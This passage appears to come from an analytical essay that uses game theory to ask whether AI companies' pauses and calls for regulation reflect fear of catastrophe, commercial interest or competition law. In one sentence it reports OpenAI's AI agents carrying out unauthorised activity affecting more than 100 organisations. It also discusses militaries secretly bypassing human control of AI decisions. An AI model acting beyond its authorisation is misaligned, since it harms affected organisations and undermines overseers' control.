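Bessent said that human control of major military operations had "nothing to do with competition". If he is right, the agreement resembles the partial test ban, which reduced a shared harm but left the military contest largely unchanged. But Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military wants to use AI to speed up its decisions and act faster than its enemies. If so, waiting for a human would slow its response, and each side could gain by secretly skipping that step. A rival could not easily detect this, because an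 attack ordered by a machine may look the same from outside as one ordered by a person. Liao also warned that without clear limits, commanders under pressure might simply accept the machine's recommendations.

### Other explanations for pausing and for calling for limits

A company may pause because an accident would be costly to it alone. OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Such incidents can bring lawsuits, investigations and lost customers, which would give a company reason to repair its systems even if it thought a global catastrophe impossible. In the games, a private cost of this kind can make restraint the best choice, in which case the restraint is not evidence about *c*.

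Employees may also influence the decision. Ya Libnan's article reports that many at OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies can no longer safely release their most powerful internal models, and that some want to stop training new ones. A pause may help keep these employees. Amodei writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of its responsible practices, and that rival companies became interested in a practice once candidates cited it as their reason for rejecting those companies' offers. If caution attracts scarce researchers, it puts a company at less of a disadvantage than it does in the models.

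Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, UA.News reports. Its prospectus, filed on 26 October, had already disclosed a delay of more than a month and warned that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors", according to Tech Trenches. The blog's author believes that Anthropic did delay something, because false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk, but notes that nobody outside the company can check the original date. The shares rose by about 7% on the morning of Amodei's announcement, possibly because investors saw the delay as harmless or even attractive, but index funds also had to buy the shares that day.

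Huamani and Chan (2026) report in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that OpenAI said it would not go public in 2026 while it continued its safety work. Postponing a share offering could be a much larger sacrifice than an 11-day pause, but it could also be a sensible commercial decision for a company that had just disclosed serious security failures.

Competition law may explain why companies ask for legislation instead of making a private agreement. In September, a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company SpaceXAI of illegally agreeing to slow development, possibly harming their subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Since even companies that trusted each other completely would have reason to avoid a private deal, AI companies' calls for a law do not show that they are in a prisoner's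 dilemma.

A law might also favour companies that are already ahead. If a rule raised a leader's chance of winning from 60% to 70%, the leader would gain 0.1 even if the risk of catastrophe were zero. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the regulation would benefit the companies it covers. He argues that large companies can absorb the fixed costs of audits and similar requirements, but that these costs would burden the makers of small custom models. Brivael Le Pogam, the co-founder of an AI video company, argues that rules aimed only at frontier companies would let those companies write the rules and keep newcomers out.

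These objections are stronger against some of Amodei's proposals than others. Audits and evaluators could favour large companies, especially if the law covered small models too. Requiring companies to wait before using a new model to help build the next one would slow those at the frontier and give those behind them time to catch up. A leading company that only wanted to protect its position would have little reason to propose this, unless the companies behind it also had to wait. A company can also support a rule both out of self-interest and because it fears catastrophe, so showing that it would profit from the rule does not show that its warnings are insincere.

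Anthropic's next decision may be more informative than its announcement. Amodei has said the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. If it does so while its rivals continue to train and release new models, it will be choosing to fall behind them, which a company in a stag hunt would not normally do. The share offering could no longer explain that choice, but fear of an accident that harmed only Anthropic still could.
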